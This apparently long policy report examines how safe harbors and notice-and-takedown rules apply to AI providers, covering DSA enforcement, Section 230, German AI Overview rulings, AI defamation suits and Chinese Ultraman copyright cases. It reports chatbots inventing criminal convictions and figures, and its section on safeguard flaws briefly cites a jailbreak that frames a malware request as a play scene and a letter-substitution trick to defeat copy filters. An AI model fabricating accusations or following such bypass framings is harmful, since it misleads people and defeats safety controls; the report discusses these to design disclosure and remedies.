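Commitments can work much faster. In April 2024 TikTok Lite, a smaller version of the TikTok app, had a rewards program that gave users points for tasks such as watching videos. On April 22 the Commission opened proceedings and announced that it intended to impose interim measures suspending the program while the case continued. Within two days TikTok had suspended the program on its own, and in August it made a binding commitment to withdraw it from the EU.

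This case was unusually easy. The program was new, TikTok could remove it without touching the main app, and the Commission threatened an immediate order instead of a fine two years later. A company will presumably fight much harder for a feature that its business depends on.

TikTok settled a second case, over advertising transparency, on the day the Commission fined X. In June 2025 the Commission accepted AliExpress's commitments on some issues and appointed a trustee to monitor them. But on the same day it issued preliminary findings on other issues, and those findings led to the record fine.

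The cases that could change the platforms' main products are still open. In preliminary findings against TikTok, Facebook and Instagram, the Commission objects to infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and highly personalized recommendations. These features keep people watching, which increases the companies' advertising revenue, and no final decision yet requires any company to give them up. If the Commission confirms its findings and the courts uphold them, the DSA will have been enforced against the same design choices that American plaintiffs are suing over.

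### Are the services any safer?

The DSA has clearly changed what companies document. They now publish assessments and audits, and they have sent billions of moderation decisions to a public database. There is less evidence that the DSA has changed their products. TikTok Lite is the clearest case, because anyone in the EU could see that the rewards were gone. X's new archive and data access will also be real changes, but they help researchers study the service and do not directly protect its users. The election measures were probably partly real, but the evidence for them comes from the companies' own descriptions.

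Evidence that harm has fallen is weaker still. Schneider and Rizoiu, cited by Trujillo and colleagues, used a mathematical model fitted to real data and concluded that rapid action on highly harmful content could reduce harm under the DSA. This is an estimate of what the law might achieve if platforms acted quickly, and HateAid's tests suggest that they often don't.

Good studies are also hard to design. Researchers could evaluate NetzDG by comparing German users with Austrian ones, but the DSA applies in both countries. A comparison with users outside the EU would miss any improvement that a company made worldwide. Researchers could compare services just above the threshold of 45 million users with services just below it, but there are too few of them, and they can differ in more than size, as a pornography site and a video-game platform do. Stripchat, a pornography site, lost its designation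 in 2025 because it had too few users, so researchers could study what it does now that the duties have ended. But it is only one company, and the Commission continued its case against it.

Britain's Online Safety Act, which also requires services to assess their risks, adds little evidence. One of its compliance deadlines coincided with the start of unexpected growth on Website A, the deepfake forum studied by Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro. But that forum is offshore and ignores complaints, so it is a poor test of how the act affects a company like Meta.

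Companies themselves could measure harm. In October 2026 the Commission accepted an action plan from Temu, which has promised to use "reliable metrics" to test whether its measures reduce the spread of illegal products, according to The Brussels Times' *EU forces Temu to act after €200m fine under European digital law* (2026). An interim assessment is due within four months. To check Temu's results, outside researchers would need enough data to repeat the calculation. Ranucci and colleagues report that their access under Article 40 has not been reliable so far.

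## Do existing safe harbors protect AI providers?

The safe harbors described so far assume that someone other than the service wrote the content, as when a user posts a libel on Facebook. When a chatbot produces the libel, it is much less clear that someone else wrote it. ChatGPT's designation under the Digital Services Act imposes systemic-risk duties on OpenAI, its provider, but does not determine who is liable for a false answer.

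Suppose a landlord asks a chatbot about a woman who has applied to rent a flat. The chatbot replies that a court convicted her of fraud in 2019. She has no criminal record, and nobody has ever written that she does. The landlord turns her down. Can the company that runs the chatbot rely on an existing safe harbor if she sues?

### Section 230: who supplied the accusation?

Whether Section 230 protects the company depends on who supplied the accusation, because the law covers only information from "another information content provider".

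No candidate fits perfectly as the author of a chatbot's answer. Tran (2026), in *Design Obligation or Third-Party Liability?*, points out that the user starts the exchange but does not write the answer, the developer builds the model but does not write the response, and the model is not a legal person. But Section 230 does not require a sole author, since partial responsibility is enough. The provider trained the model and ran it on its own servers, while the landlord contributed only a question, so on an ordinary reading the provider is at least partly responsible. Christopher Cox, who co-wrote Section 230, also thinks it does not protect chatbot output, according to Brown, in *Does Section 230 Protect AI*.

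A ruling against LiveRamp, a data broker that sells files on individuals, supports this reading. The court held that LiveRamp was the content provider of those files because it was partly responsible for creating them. Goldman (2026), in *A Massive Roundup of Section 230 Decisions*, dislikes some of the court's language about "shaping" content. Still, the chatbot is a clearer case of a content provider than the data broker is, since the broker presumably starts from records that somebody else made.

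Providers can argue that Section 230 protects them because a language model learned its phrases from text that other people wrote and answers only when a user asks. According to Crowell & Moring's *The Pipe, Not the Posts* (2026), two federal appeals courts held in 2019 that Section 230 covered automated recommendations on social networks because the tools were content-neutral. One could regard a chatbot as a more elaborate tool of that kind, which rearranges other people's text on request.

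This argument works best when the chatbot's answer has a source. If a local newspaper had wrongly reported a conviction and the chatbot repeated the report, the woman could sue the newspaper. Section 230 normally leaves the victim someone else to sue, at least in principle. In the original example she has no one else to sue, because the landlord only asked a question and none of the people whose writing went into the training data accused her of anything. The provider's case is therefore weakest when the model has invented the accusation.

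### Quotations, summaries and edits

Many AI features fall between carrying text and composing it. Gray and Block (2024), in *Beyond the Search Bar*, note that people use chatbots much like search engines, which blurs the line between a service that finds content and one that creates it. Goldman (2026), in *Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy*, draws a possible dividing line from recent case law, under which Section 230 covers verbatim copies of other people's material but not anything new that the model adds. The table applies this line to four common features. The first three results are predictions because courts have hardly ruled on those features.

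| AI feature | Example | Likely result under Section 230 |
|---|---|---|
| Quotation | A chatbot repeats a newspaper's false sentence word for word | Probably protected, because the newspaper supplied the sentence |
| Summary | A site condenses 50 restaurant reviews into one paragraph | Uncertain if the paragraph is faithful; probably unprotected if it adds a claim that no reviewer made |
| Editing | A user drafts a post accusing a neighbor of theft, and the AI rewrites it | Probably protected if the AI only corrects the grammar; doubtful if it adds an accusation |
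| Moderation | A social network uses AI to decide which posts to remove | Protected, as a federal court in California held in Ryan v. X Corp. (2024) |

The best evidence on editing comes from Bouck v. Meta. Investors sued Meta over advertisements on Facebook and Instagram that drew them into a pump-and-dump scheme, in which fraudsters promote a cheap stock and sell their shares at the inflated price. The scammers had allegedly used Advantage+ Creative, a Meta tool that generates text and pictures for an advertiser's message. On March 24, 2026, a federal judge in Northern California refused to dismiss the case under Section 230. He reasoned that the scammers had provided the inspiration, but the added language was "still the creation of Meta". The same day, he dismissed a companion suit, Suddeth v. Meta, under Section 230. The plaintiffs in that suit complained only that Meta's algorithms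 had spread the scammers' advertisements.

But on June 11 the judge dismissed Bouck as well. He reasoned that if Meta had helped write false statements that sold shares, the suit was really about securities fraud, and a federal statute bars suits of this kind under state law. Goldman observes that the argument that got the investors' case past Section 230 also led to its dismissal. The March ruling is still the most direct one on AI-written text, but it rested on the investors' allegations, which were never tested against evidence.

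Courts disagree about whether Section 230 protects personalized feeds, even when those feeds contain only other people's posts. In Anderson v. TikTok (2024), a federal appeals court denied Section 230 protection to personalized recommendations that had shown a dangerous challenge to a child. The following year, a New York appeals court protected Meta's recommendations. Quinn Emanuel's *Artificial Intelligence Update* (2026) suggests that this split may matter for AI systems that write original content. If choosing a video for a child can count as a platform's own conduct, then writing a sentence about a rental applicant more clearly counts as the AI provider's own conduct.

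### Section 512: the wrong kind of copying

Section 512 covers only copyright claims, so it could never protect the provider against the woman's libel suit. To test it, suppose the landlord also asks for a newspaper's article about rental fraud, and the chatbot reproduces most of it without permission. The section has four safe harbors, for different activities:

- Section 512(a) covers transmitting material that someone else selected, without changing it, as an internet access provider does. The chatbot's provider generates the text on its own servers.
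- Section 512(b) covers caching, which means keeping temporary copies of web pages so that they load faster. A model can reproduce an article it learned in training, but it does not keep a temporary copy of the newspaper's page for this purpose.
- Section 512(c) covers material stored at the direction of a user. The landlord asked for the article but did not upload it.
- Section 512(d) covers search engines and other tools that refer users to material elsewhere. It might protect a link below the answer, but hardly the paragraphs above it.

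A safe harbor for responding to complaints about users' uploads does not address the copying that companies do to assemble training data. *Talkin' 'Bout AI Generation* (Lee, Cooper and Grimmelmann, 2024) divides generative AI into eight stages, from the creation of books and pictures, through data collection and model training, to deployment, the generation of outputs and further adjustment. Most users see only the generation stage. By then, companies have already made the training copies without any user telling them to.

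Existing safe harbors fit some parts of an AI service better than others. If a user pastes a pirated article into a conversation and the provider stores it, the provider acts much like an ordinary host. A model host that stores files uploaded by others does too. Cox v. Sony may help a provider against claims over its users' infringement, but not against claims over its own copying.

### EU hosting: what did the user provide?

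Article 6 of the Digital Services Act protects a host from liability for information "provided by a recipient of the service" (here, the user). According to Verfassungsblog's *Beyond Intermediaries* (2026), a chatbot's user provides only the prompt, and the system generates the rest. Article 6 might therefore cover a libel that a user typed into the chat and the provider stored, but it is a poor fit for a false statement in the chatbot's reply.

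In LG München I (2026), a Munich court ruled on a similar reply from Google's AI Overview, a generated text that appears with search results. Someone had searched for a publisher's online shop together with the German word for "scam", which Google's autocomplete had suggested. The AI Overview answered "yes", described the supposed scam and advised readers what to do. The publisher said the system had mixed it up with other companies. The first source listed, a law firm's warning, did not mention the publisher.

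On May 28, 2026, the court issued an interim injunction against most of the statements, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation. It held that the overview was Google's own content, because the text had its own wording and structure and made claims that none of the linked pages contained. The court added that only Google could influence the algorithms. Article 6 therefore did not apply.

The German rule that a search engine has to act only after notice of an obvious violation did not protect Google either. Germany's highest civil court had justified that rule by saying that people cannot sensibly use the internet without search engines. The Munich judges replied that people can find their way through the results without an AI summary. They also rejected Google's argument that users could check the links, comparing the summary to a newspaper's front page, which many people read without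 opening the paper.

Their most persuasive argument was that if Google were responsible only for obvious errors, the publisher might have no remedy for less obvious ones, since no linked website had made the accusation. The woman in the rental example would have the same problem.

The court left open the possibility that Google must check an overview only after a complaint. The publisher had already complained by email and through Google's form, and a similar text still appeared eight days after the first complaint. Grünecker's *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026) suggests that the part of the judgment about complaints may matter more to search companies than the finding that the words were Google's own. After a complaint, they may have to compare a summary with its sources even if the error is not obvious. Google has said it will appeal, according to Techdirt.

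On June 1 a Berlin court took a different view of the same feature. A perfume brand had objected to AI Overviews that named cheaper imitations of its scents and linked to the sellers. The Decoder's *Berlin court rules Google's AI Overviews are just a new search format* reports that the court regarded the overview as a "new search result format" and rejected the claim.

SKW Schwarz's *KI Flash* (2026) explains why the rulings may be compatible. The Berlin text largely stayed within the search results. Under trademark law, it also mattered whether Google had used the brand in its own commercial communication, and Google does not sell perfume. The Munich text contained accusations that appeared in no source. An invented fraud conviction is much closer to the Munich case than to the Berlin one.

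Vetrugno (2026) argues in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* that German courts are converging on direct liability. A Frankfurt court accepted it in principle in September 2025, and a Hamburg court applied personality rights to a chatbot's fabrication the same month. In May 2026, a higher court in Hamm followed on unfair-competition grounds and allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice. This somewhat overstates the courts' agreement, because the list omits the Berlin decision and the courts applied different laws. Still, the safe harbor for hosts looks unreliable for content a model fabricates.

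### Defamation suits in the United States

An AI provider without a safe harbor can still win in court. Mark Walters, a radio host, sued OpenAI in Georgia in June 2023 because ChatGPT had suggested to a user that Walters was embezzling from a gun-rights group. The trial court refused to dismiss the suit in January 2024, as Brown and Hummel report in *Judge Denies Motion to Dismiss AI Defamation Suit* (2024).

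On May 19, 2025, after both sides had gathered evidence, the same court ruled for OpenAI without a trial, on grounds that did not depend on Section 230. According to Quinn Emanuel, the court found that ChatGPT's warnings would keep a reasonable person from taking the answer as fact, and that OpenAI's efforts to reduce such errors showed neither negligence nor actual malice (knowing that a statement is false or recklessly disregarding whether it is).

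The conservative activist Robby Starbuck has had more success so far. He sued Google over 22 statements by its AI products, including invented criminal convictions and accusations of sexual assault. Google does not contend that they are true. In *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC*, the Delaware judge Adams (2026) refused on July 24 to dismiss the case. Google had argued that Starbuck failed to show damages, publication to other people or actual malice. It assumed for the purposes of its motion that AI output can be defamatory, and it did not raise Section 230. Starbuck's lawyer Baughman (2026) had argued in *Defamation by chatbot* that Section 230 does not protect such output.

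Adams distinguished the Georgia case because OpenAI had won on evidence, whereas Starbuck only had to show at this stage that he could conceivably succeed. Some of his allegations may not survive. He relies on a chatbot's statement that it had given false information about him to 2,843,917 users, but the chatbot may have invented that figure, as it invented convictions. His claim that he notified Google's legal department before the 22 statements appeared, and that Google did nothing, is stronger. If he can prove what those notices contained, they would be evidence that Google knew. A complaint can therefore matter even where no safe harbor requires a response. He dropped an earlier suit over false statements by a Meta chatbot, according to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026).

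The woman in the rental example is not a public figure, so an American court would usually require her to prove only negligence. She might still lose if the chatbot displayed clear warnings. In Munich she would not have to prove fault to get an injunction.

### Why both sides avoid Section 230

Tran wrote in April 2026 that no one had materially raised Section 230 in a case about AI-generated text. Tran overlooks Bouck, decided the month before, but the claim is consistent with OpenAI's defense against Walters and Google's motion against Starbuck. Tran thinks providers want to keep both Section 230 and the First Amendment as possible protections, and a court asked to apply them might reject both. A company that can win because of its disclaimers has little reason to take that risk.

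The two protections are also hard to combine, because the more a company insists that an answer is its own speech, the harder it is to argue that somebody else supplied the information. OpenAI has nonetheless invoked the First Amendment in a suit over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*.

Plaintiffs try to avoid basing their claims on speech. In Garcia v. Character Technologies, the family of a teenager who killed himself after months of conversations with a chatbot argued that the chatbot was a defectively designed product. A product claim concerns what the company built, such as a chatbot that imitates a person and has no safeguard for a suicidal child, so the family did not have to identify an unlawful sentence or show who wrote it. They could also rely on established standards in product law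 for how carefully a manufacturer must design and test what it sells.

In 2025, a federal court in Florida refused to dismiss the main claims. It found that the company plausibly owed users a duty of care because the risks were foreseeable. The judge also said the defendants had failed to explain "why words strung together by an LLM are speech". The court decided only that the claims could go forward, although Tran describes it as having resolved the case as a design defect. The parties later settled, so there was no verdict on whether the design was defective.

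Product liability law mainly compensates people for physical injury and damage to property, so it offers little to someone who has lost a flat because of a false accusation, who would probably have to rely on defamation law. For deaths and injuries, though, pleading a product defect is an effective way to avoid legal protections designed for publishers, much as it has been in the suits against social networks.

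### A shield that lawmakers could still offer

This uncertainty gives lawmakers leverage over AI providers. Platforms received immunity without having to moderate, and FOSTA later removed only part of it. AI providers have no comparable protection for what their models write. A legislature could offer them immunity on condition that they monitor for certain kinds of misuse, act on complaints or report serious incidents.

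*Beyond Intermediaries* proposes an arrangement of this kind for the EU. Generative AI services would accept notice-and-action duties, and the largest would also assess their systemic risks. In return, the services would get a liability exemption like the one for hosts, even though their output does not really come from a third party.

How much providers would do to get such a shield depends on how much liability it removes, as Cox v. Sony showed for access providers. If disclaimers usually defeat American defamation suits, protection against those suits alone will not give providers much reason to monitor. Protection against claims over deaths would be worth more to providers, but victims would also lose more. In Germany, even protection against injunctions over invented accusations could be valuable.

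In March 2026 the White House recommended that states should not hold AI developers liable for third parties' unlawful use of their models. If Congress enacted that recommendation without conditions, it would have less to offer developers in exchange for monitoring.

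## Could notice-and-takedown work for an AI model?

A takedown works because the material stays at a known address, where the host can delete it and anyone can check that it is gone. A chatbot's answer usually has no such address because the model generates it when someone asks, often for that person alone, and may word it differently the next time. If the answer is deleted from one user's chat history, the model can still give it to the next user who asks.

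Shamov (2025), in *Rethinking Online Intermediary Liability in the Age of Generative AI*, concludes that notice-and-takedown is obsolete for generative AI, partly because a provider cannot know about an output that does not exist yet. That is true of the first false answer, but once someone reports it, the provider can put the same question to the model repeatedly and measure how often the answer is wrong. A notice to an AI provider therefore has to describe something the model tends to do, and the remedy is a change that makes it happen less often.

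Notice-and-takedown would be more practical for some complaints than others. A complaint could be about a false accusation, a copyrighted character, a flaw that defeats the model's safeguards, or a customer who has built something abusive on the model.

### False accusations

In 2023 the American law professor Eugene Volokh proposed a libel rule he calls "notice-and-blocking". He explains it in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Knowing/Reckless Falsehood Theories in "Large Libel Models" Lawsuits Against AI Companies* using the example of R.R., a man about whom a chatbot invented a federal prosecution and press quotations.

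R.R. tells the company that the quotations do not exist. An employee searches the publications, finds nothing, and adds the accusation to a list of statements the chatbot should not make. Software then checks each answer against the list before the user sees it and deletes any match, so nobody has to retrain the model. If the company ignores R.R. and the chatbot keeps repeating the accusation, the company is knowingly or recklessly spreading a falsehood, for which even a public official can sue.

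For this to work, the notice needs to include the question, the answer, the date, and a reason to think the answer is false. An employee needs to be able to check that reason quickly. The notice should also include the model version and whether the chatbot searched the web. If the accusation came from a web page, the provider can stop the chatbot from using that page and may not need a filter.

Volokh limits the duty in two ways. He is inclined not to make the company investigate when its chatbot accurately reports an accusation from a credible source and the accused person says the source is wrong. He also asks only for reasonable steps, because any filter will miss some rewordings and block some innocent mentions. Users can trick many filters, but he expects few to try here. People who ask about R.R. usually want to know the truth about him, and they would have good reason to doubt an accusation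 they had to trick the chatbot into making.

*Regulating Chatbot Output via Inter-Informational Competition* (2024) predicts that copyright's notice system would suffer "transplant rejection" if lawmakers applied it to chatbots. Chatbot conversations are private, so a false answer does little social harm unless the user spreads it. People disagree about what counts as problematic information, so providers would receive many vague complaints, and researchers would need a lot of time to fix the model in response. The article would keep complaint systems voluntary, since competition already pushes companies to improve their answers.

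The point about vague complaints is a good reason to reject notices that an answer is "misleading" or "offensive", but a much weaker reason to reject notices about an invented criminal conviction, which an employee can often check. The cost objection mostly applies to retraining, which Volokh's filter avoids, though somebody would still have to read the notices. A private answer can do serious harm if the one person who reads it is a landlord or an employer. Competition does not help the victim much either, because the customer is often someone else, such as a landlord who believes the false answer and so has no reason to switch to another chatbot.

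Over-removal is a serious risk, as it is with copyright notices. The easiest filter withholds every answer that contains the complainant's name. If R.R. were a dentist, patients could no longer use the chatbot to find him or any other dentist with the same name. Someone with a real conviction might also send a notice to hide it.

German law already has a similar rule for search engines. Feng, in *Liability of Generative AI for Outputs*, notes that once someone tells a search engine's operator that an autocomplete suggestion violates their personality rights, the operator must prevent future violations of that kind. Feng would also make an AI provider's duties depend on knowledge of a violation, and would not count voluntary filtering as proof of that knowledge.

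China's highest court issued similar guidance on September 7, 2026. According to Zhao, in *China sets a judicial benchmark for AI disputes*, a provider may be liable if it fails to act promptly after receiving proper notice that its service is generating content that infringes someone's personality rights. Yicai Global's *China's Top Court Issues First AI Judicial Ruling Guidance* explains that the guidance borrows from the safe harbors because a provider can hardly foresee what users will type or review each result, but it can act once the victim notifies it. The guidance covers how courts should apply existing law and does not create new law.

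Providers in China have some protection before any notice arrives. In December 2025 the Hangzhou Internet Court found a chatbot company not liable for a false answer, according to CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI "Hallucinations"* (2026). The company had used the industry's common methods to improve accuracy and had warned users about errors. In the most serious cases, waiting for the provider to respond to a notice may take too long. CADE Project's *China's Supreme People's Court issues AI-generated content guidelines* reports that courts may grant injunctions against content that threatens serious and irreversible harm, such as an altered picture of someone's face used to spread false sexual claims.

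### One notice from start to finish

None of these rules specifies how often an accusation may recur before the provider has failed. A hypothetical case shows how one could measure this frequency. In the earlier example, a landlord asked a chatbot about a woman, here called Anna Weber, and it falsely said she had been convicted of fraud.

Weber sends the provider the landlord's question, the answer, and an official certificate that she has no criminal record. An employee checks the certificate and writes 20 questions that a landlord, an employer or a new acquaintance might ask about her. Because answers vary, the provider runs each question 50 times, which gives 1,000 answers. The accusation appears in 120 of them, a recurrence rate of 12%. The rate is about the same with web search switched off, so the accusation comes from the model itself, and blocking a web page would not help.

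The provider adds the accusation to its filter and tests again with 20 new questions. The engineers who built the filter have not seen these questions, so they can't adjust it to pass the test. The provider also asks 200 legitimate questions, for example about Weber's work or about another Anna Weber who really was convicted of fraud.

| Test | Number of answers | Before the filter | After the filter |
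|---|---|---|---|
| Answers that accuse Weber of fraud | 1,000 | 120 (12%) | 6 (0.6%) |
| Legitimate answers that the filter withholds | 200 | 0 | 9 (4.5%) |

An employee reads the six failures and finds that all six contain the phrase "went to prison for deceiving a bank", which the filter did not match to the original accusation against Weber. The nine withheld answers were all about the other Anna Weber. The provider can now correct both faults, which it could not have found by running the landlord's question once.

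If the answers were independent, the true recurrence rate after the filter would probably lie between 0.3% and 1.3%. The real uncertainty is larger because 50 answers to the same question tend to resemble one another, so adding new questions would improve the test more than repeating the old ones. A small test can also be falsely reassuring, because if the provider had collected only 100 answers and found no accusation, the true rate could still have been about 3%.

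Whether 0.6% is low enough depends on how many people ask. If 30 people a year ask the chatbot about Weber, the filter reduces the expected number of false accusations from about four a year to one every five or six years. If 100,000 people a year ask about a politician, the same rate would leave 600 false accusations a year. A fixed maximum rate for everyone would therefore make little sense.

Weber cannot easily run a thousand tests herself, so the provider should send her the results, and someone independent should be able to repeat the tests. The provider also has to keep the test questions and rerun them whenever it replaces the model, because a new model may make the same mistake in different words.

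### Copyrighted characters

A copyright notice about a model gives a prompt where a notice to a platform would give a web address. The owner has to identify the work, show that they hold the rights, and supply sample outputs along with the prompts and settings that reproduce the work. The provider can then run the prompts and count how many of the pictures are too similar to the original, although people may disagree about borderline cases.

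The Guangzhou Internet Court ordered a remedy of this kind in February 2024. Bird & Bird's *Liability of AI Service Providers for Copyright Infringement* (2024) describes the decision as the world's first on the question. A website offered an image generator that ran on another company's model through an API. The Chinese licensee of Ultraman, a Japanese superhero, prompted it for a picture of "Ultraman Dyna" and got a close likeness. The court held that the website had infringed copyright and ordered it to use technical measures, such as keyword filters, to prevent similar pictures. It rejected the excuse that another company supplied the model.

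The court refused to order the website to remove Ultraman pictures from the training data, because another company had trained the model. The licensee had not sued that company. The website had to pay only 10,000 yuan (about $1,400) of the 300,000 demanded, partly because it had tried to prevent further infringement.

A keyword filter is cheap but easy to get around. A user can describe a silver and red giant with glowing eyes without typing "Ultraman". The filter may also block someone who wants a history of the television series or a parody. Comparing each output with the protected work is better, but Feng points out that such filters can miss altered copies and that a user can bypass them with a single instruction. For example, a user might ask for a novel's text with some letters replaced by numbers. A filter that looks for copies also does not help against false statements, which need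 not resemble anything in the training data.

The provider could try to change the model instead. Deleting a work from the training data has no effect on a finished model unless the provider trains it again, which is very expensive to do for one complaint. Further training can teach a model to refuse certain requests. Machine unlearning tries to remove the influence of particular data without starting over, but in 2025 Feng still called it an emerging field and based no legal duty on it.

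Feng gives no failure rates for filters or unlearning, and Volokh's confidence in blocking also rests on argument rather than tests. A law that prescribed one technique would therefore be a mistake. A law could instead require the provider to show through repeated tests that the reported output has become rare and that lawful outputs still get through.

### Models trained by users

The Ultraman case in Hangzhou was closer to ordinary hosting. The defendant ran a platform where users could train LoRA models, which are small add-ons that adjust a larger model's output. Users uploaded pictures of Ultraman, trained an add-on with them and shared it. Others could then combine it with the platform's base model and reliably generate the character.

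The platform argued that the safe harbor protected it because its users had supplied the pictures. According to China IP Law Update's *Hangzhou Internet Court* (2025), the court agreed that the platform did not necessarily have to review users' training pictures or results in advance. But it held the platform liable for contributing to the infringement because the platform should have known about it, and the court awarded 30,000 yuan. An appeals court upheld the platform's liability on December 30, 2024.

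The trial court considered the following points:

- The platform earned membership fees and rewarded users for publishing models.
- Ultraman is famous, and infringing pictures appeared on the homepage and on the covers of the add-ons.
- Outputs are normally hard to predict, but the add-on produced the character consistently, and other users could reuse it again and again.
- The user agreement said the platform would not review uploads. After the lawsuit began, the platform blocked the material and started checking for infringement, which showed that it could have done so earlier.

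The last point could discourage companies from improving their safeguards after a complaint if courts treat each improvement as proof of earlier neglect. The point about consistent output is more persuasive. A general image model might produce Ultraman among millions of other things, whereas this add-on existed to produce him. The add-on was a stored file that a copyright owner could identify in a notice and the platform could delete. According to Chambers' *Trade Marks and Copyright 2026* (2026), the court ordered the platform to delete the infringing pictures immediately. Deleting the add-on as well makes it much harder to generate more of them, although the base model remains.

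A Shanghai court reached a different result in November 2025. A user had trained and shared an add-on that reproduced Medusa, a character from the series *Fights Break Sphere*. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) report in *Intellectual Property 2026* that the court held the user liable but cleared the platform, which had a complaint mechanism and copyright terms in its user agreement. There was no evidence that the platform was at fault. The judgment was not public when they wrote, so it is hard to know how much the outcome depended on the complaint mechanism and how much on whether the infringement was obvious. If courts accept having a complaint form as sufficient care, platforms will have little reason to make it work.

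### Who should send the notices?

The person harmed is often badly placed to complain. Weber learned of the accusation only if the landlord told her, and a group that a chatbot regularly slanders may have no single victim who can sue. In 2023 the legal scholars Hacker, Engel and Mauer proposed extending the core of the Digital Services Act's moderation rules, including notice and action, to large generative models. The proposal also includes trusted flaggers, expert organizations whose notices platforms must handle first.

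Trusted flaggers would partly answer the objection about vague complaints. An organization that knows the law on hate speech could collect reports from many users, test the model with different prompts, and send the provider one well-documented notice. It could also repeat the tests later to see whether the fix still worked. Feng supports notices from trusted flaggers for services that are open to the public.

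Funding this work would be a problem, since testing a model many times takes more effort than reporting a post. A 2026 study of trusted flaggers under the existing law is titled *There is literally zero funding*. Providers could contribute to a common fund, but flaggers that depend on it might hesitate to criticize those providers.

The proposal also assumed that the Digital Services Act did not already cover these models. Lorente and Gardhouse (2026), in *Between search and platform*, argue that ChatGPT is a hosting service because it stores users' inputs and custom GPTs (versions of the chatbot that users set up for particular purposes). Their argument is convincing for the stored material, but the act's rules still require a notice to give the content's exact location. The rules would need a new provision for answers the model has yet to generate, which could accept the prompt and a record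 of repeated tests instead of a location.

### Flaws in the safeguards

Some notices report a flaw in the model rather than a particular illegal output. For example, a researcher might discover that a chatbot will write malware if the user presents the request as a scene in a play. Anyone who learns the trick can use it, and it may also work on other companies' models. Publishing the notice, as the Lumen archive does with copyright complaints, would help attackers exploit the flaw before the provider had fixed it.

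Software companies have long dealt with such discoveries through coordinated disclosure, in which a researcher privately reports a vulnerability and gives the company time to fix it. In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) try to build something similar for AI. They continue work from 2025 in which Longpre and others found that AI flaw reporting was neither streamlined nor interoperable. They define a flaw broadly enough to include safety problems that involve no attacker and have not yet harmed anyone.

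One study compared 12 systems for reporting flaws and incidents, run by AI developers, security organizations and incident databases, and consulted 49 experts. Many researchers did not know where to report a flaw. One form had 7 fields and another had 53. Only three of the 12 systems accepted anonymous reports. Most asked for little more than the model's name, although developers said they also needed its version, the user's location, and whether the user had reached it through an app, an API or another company's product. A flaw in the provider's own app might not exist in the API, where different filters may apply.

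Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers share reports with competitors, even where the same flaw probably affects several models. A researcher who wants every affected developer to fix it has to fill in a separate form for each company. Their system, FLARE-AI, produces one machine-readable report and sends it to the developers and security organizations the researcher selects. The form has six required questions and shows others only when relevant. If a report concerns sexual images of children, the system directs the researcher to the proper authorities, because even possessing the evidence may be a crime.

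The design addresses real problems, but Longpre and colleagues have not yet measured whether it increases reporting or speeds up repairs. They acknowledge that attackers could target a system that handles reports of unfixed flaws. FLARE-AI reduces this risk by not storing the reports centrally, though each recipient must still protect its copy. Large companies may find it easier than small ones to connect their systems to FLARE-AI. Participation is voluntary, so a developer doesn't have to act on even a perfect report.

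Checking a repair is harder here than in Weber's case, because users will try to get around it. If the provider blocks requests set in a play, someone will try a film script or a poem. Testers therefore need to keep inventing new variants, because a low recurrence rate on last month's prompts is weak evidence that the repair works. A filter could also refuse lawful requests, such as a novelist's request for a scene about a hacker or a student's question about how a virus spreads, so the provider should test these alongside the attacks.

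### Abusive products built on a model

A notice about a deployer's product comes closest to an ordinary takedown notice. Suppose a company uses an image model through an API to offer an app that turns photographs of classmates into nude pictures. A notice can identify the app by its name and address, and the model provider can close the company's account.

The person complaining has to describe what the app does and supply evidence, but may not know which model it uses. The provider can check whether the app uses its model by sending a harmless, distinctive request through the app and searching its records for that request. If the request appears there, the provider has identified the account without asking the deployer. It can then demand an explanation, apply a stricter filter to the account or close it.

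Feng would exempt providers that supply models to businesses from acting on such notices, arguing that the deployer knows the purpose of its product, can foresee the likely violations and should filter the outputs. Contracts can support this arrangement. Microsoft and Google, for example, promise to cover certain legal claims against business customers that take precautions such as filtering.

That division of work makes sense when a language school's tutoring app occasionally produces a false statement, because the school can correct the app and the provider may know little about it. It fails when the deployer is the abuser, since the makers of a nudify app will not filter out the pictures they sell. The Guangzhou decision does not settle what duties a model's supplier has, because only the website was in court. A reasonable rule would send most notices to the deployer first and require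 the provider to act if the deployer ignores them or if the product's main purpose is unlawful.

After closing the account, the provider can check compliance by repeating its distinctive request. If the request no longer reaches its servers but the app still works, the deployer has probably moved to another model, and the closure has only displaced the abuse. If the request arrives through a new account, the deployer has signed up again.

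Over-removal would mean cutting off a lawful business and all its users because of a false complaint, perhaps from a competitor. The provider could reduce this risk by giving the deployer a chance to reply before closing the account, unless the delay would expose people to serious harm. Custom GPTs are easier to handle because the provider stores each one and can delete it without affecting the rest of its creator's account.

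## Should AI providers watch their users and report them?

A notice can only come from someone who has seen the problem. When a user plans a shooting in a private conversation with a chatbot, usually only the provider can detect it. The large providers of hosted models look for such conversations under rules they wrote themselves, and they sometimes call the police. Lawmakers have to decide how much of this to leave to the companies.

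### What providers do now

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes how the company monitors ChatGPT. Software first scans what users write and do, using classifiers (programs that sort text into categories such as "threat" or "harmless"), reasoning models, blocklists and the hash-matching that platforms use to find known files. Trained staff then read flagged conversations in context. A question about how quickly a school can lock its doors might come from a worried parent, but it is more worrying if the same user was angry at a named classmate the day before.

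The reviewers can dismiss the flag, close the account or pass the case on for deeper investigation. After a ban, OpenAI tries to close the user's other accounts and stop them from opening new ones. The user can appeal. OpenAI notifies the police when conversations indicate "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others".

Providers can also take milder steps. Since July, parents who have linked their account to their teenager's get an alert if OpenAI deactivates the teenager's account over violence, according to *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026). In October, OpenAI announced that ChatGPT would also be able to end a conversation if the user is fixating on violence, and that the company might pause an account after this happens several times.

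Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) describes how the company, which makes Claude, detects violations itself, takes reports from users, and acts against violators' accounts.

AI providers publish some of their findings as threat reports. In August, OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) described a group of accounts that promoted the International Burke Institute, a self-described "expert community" based in Israel. AI-generated social media posts led investigators to a website full of copied academic work, with a "sovereignty" index that favored Russia. The campaign apparently reached few people, but a public report lets other companies look for the same operation on their own services, which a quiet ban does not.

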